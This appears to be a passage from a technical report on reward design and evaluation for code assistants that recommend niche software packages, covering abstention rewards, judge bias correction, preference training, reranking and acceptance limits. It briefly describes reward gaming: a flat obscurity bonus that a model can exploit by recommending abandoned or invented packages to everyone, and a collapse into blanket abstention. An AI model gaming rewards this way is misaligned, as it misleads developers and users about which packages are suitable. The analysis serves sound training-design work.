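**Abstention** should score higher than an error. *TruthRL* (2025) shows that if both score −1, training doesn't favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer, and abstention almost disappears. But *KARL* (2026) found that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can cause too much abstention early in training. If the sampled answers to a hard question are all errors or abstentions, training favors the abstentions. Once every sampled answer abstains, the rewards are equal and learning stops. This is most likely to happen with niche requests.

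*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the drift penalty can also fail to prevent this collapse. Its remedy resembles a method that rewards correct answers and accurately stated confidence, rather than rewarding abstention directly.

Another approach varies the reward for abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the base reward is one minus the model's estimated chance of success, with an adjustment if the model abstains too much or too little overall. The base reward would be about 0.1 on a request with a 90% chance of success and 0.8 on one with a 20% chance. For packages, this would reward abstaining most on niche requests. A small fixed reward avoids that, but the developer still has to check that the model's confidence is accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves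 that a confidence threshold is the best rule for abstaining, but the proof assumes that confidence matches accuracy.

### Correcting a judge that favors famous packages

If an AI judge supplies the relevance scores, it may rate NumPy highly whatever the request. Per-item centering, which subtracts each item's average score, could correct this. It made product recommendations more varied in work by Li and colleagues, who estimated each product's average score from 4,000 sampled user histories. A developer could estimate each package's average score from several thousand requests and leave the existence penalty unchanged.

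Full centering could overcorrect, because NumPy deserves a high average if it suits many requests. Suppose the judge gives NumPy 0.60 on average, although it suits only 40% of the sampled requests. The judge's average excess is then 0.20. The niche libraries average 0.05 and suit 5% of requests, so their excess is zero. The table compares the two corrections:

| Relevance score | SEG-Y: NumPy | SEG-Y: segyio | Matrices: NumPy | Matrices: niche library |
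|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the judge | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| After subtracting the average | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| After subtracting the excess | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the whole average fixes the SEG-Y request but ranks another package above NumPy for matrices. Subtracting only the excess gives the right package for both requests. This requires a sample of requests for which experts or tests have established the suitable packages, and nobody appears to have tried it on package recommendations.

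### Why a flat bonus for obscurity backfires

A simpler idea is to give the model extra reward for recommending any package with few downloads. Since the extra reward doesn't depend on the request, the model can get it by recommending an abandoned package to everyone.

The bonus can also increase the share of invented names. If the developer in Case B keeps the penalty of 1 and adds a reward of 0.5 for every real niche name, the average reward is 0.70 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.05 for a niche attempt and −0.01 for a popular one. Training with β = 0.5 then raises niche attempts from 40% to 42.9% of answers and invented names from 12.6% to 13.4%. If invented names also receive the bonus, because nobody has downloaded them, their share rises to 15.5%.

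### Changing the training examples

Developers who use DPO can make the model's own overused answers the rejected responses in training pairs, as SPRec does. For the geophysicist's request, segyio would be the preferred answer and NumPy the rejected one. The data should also include requests for which NumPy is right, so that the model learns when to use NumPy rather than learning to avoid it altogether.

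In *RosePO*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a recommender to choose from 20 candidates, using a mixture of rejected items: the model's own mistakes, items similar to the user's past choices, and popular items. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. On Steam, the popularity bias fell from 0.25 to 0.17, where zero means that recommendations are as popular as the user's past choices. On Goodreads, the original model recommended less popular books than users had chosen, with a bias of −0.26, and training moved it further from zero, to −0.33. Developers should therefore check whether a model's recommendations are more or less popular than users' past choices before trying to reduce the bias.

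Training a model to reject good answers can make it less accurate. In *RosePO*, the share of correct first choices on MovieLens fell from 46.7% to 44.0% when the rejected items were only those resembling the user's history. The paper's method gives a training pair less weight when a conventional recommender estimates that the user might like the rejected item. For packages, the developer can leave out any pair whose rejected package would also work.

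Adding examples with niche answers is another option, but the earlier experiments showed that training on obscure facts can reduce accuracy. It is safer to use names that the model already produces reliably or to include the registry entry in the prompt. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which lowers the probability of tokens from popular items that compete with niche ones, but doesn't do the same to tokens from niche items.

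Small losses on popular requests can still outweigh larger gains on niche ones. If 90% of requests need a popular package and 10% need a niche one, losing one percentage point of accuracy on popular requests cancels a gain of nine points on niche requests. The developer can give niche requests more weight, but should decide how much before seeing the results.

### Reranking toward a chosen mix

When several packages suit a request, the developer can adjust the final ranking without retraining the model. The program gets perhaps ten candidates from the model, removes the unsuitable ones and reorders the rest to bring the overall mix closer to the reference. If pandas has a suitability score of 0.90 and Polars 0.88, putting Polars first lowers the top suitability score by only 0.02. Promoting a package that scores 0.40 would lower it much more, so the program should cap this loss, for example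 at 0.05.

The target should apply across many requests, because forcing every list to match it would give the geophysicist popular packages that can't read the file's headers. Reranking can't recover segyio if the model never suggests it.

Limiting a model to a list of allowed items can also change the mix of what it recommends. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a YouTube system that could recommend only from a list of 20 million fresh items, a restriction that improved the company's main performance measures. A coding assistant could similarly reserve one of three suggestions for newer or less popular packages, but it should leave that slot empty when none fits.

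### Acceptance criteria

The developer should set the limits before training and reject any model that misses one of them. The right values depend on the application. For the earlier test with 100 niche requests, in which the original model answered 40 correctly, they might be:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Answers to niche requests with an invented name | At most 5% |
| Niche recall | At least 50% |
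| Popular but unsuitable answers to niche requests | At most 35% |
| Accuracy on requests that need a popular package | No more than 2 points below the original |
| Distinct first choices across all requests | No more than 5% below the original |

All three possible training results in that test had a 5% invention rate, so a limit on inventions alone would have accepted them all. The limit on niche recall rejects both the model that shifted to popular packages and the one that mostly abstained.

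The margin of error should also fall within the limits. An agent that installs packages without asking needs a much stricter limit on invented names than 5%, and a small test can't show that the agent meets it. Even if none of 300 independently sampled names is invented, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer should keep some requests out of both training and tuning.

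The developer has to repeat all the measurements for each new version of the model, because its niche names may be more or less reliable than before. If the judge changes, the developer also has to recalculate the corrections to its scores.

After a registry update, the developer should run a shorter test that includes newly published packages. Rebuilding the list for restricted decoding is fast. *PackMonitor* built its automaton for about 700,000 names in 4.4 seconds. But adding every new name immediately could let in slopsquatted packages. A security check reduces this risk, but a long delay would exclude legitimate new packages, so the developer should measure recall on those packages separately.
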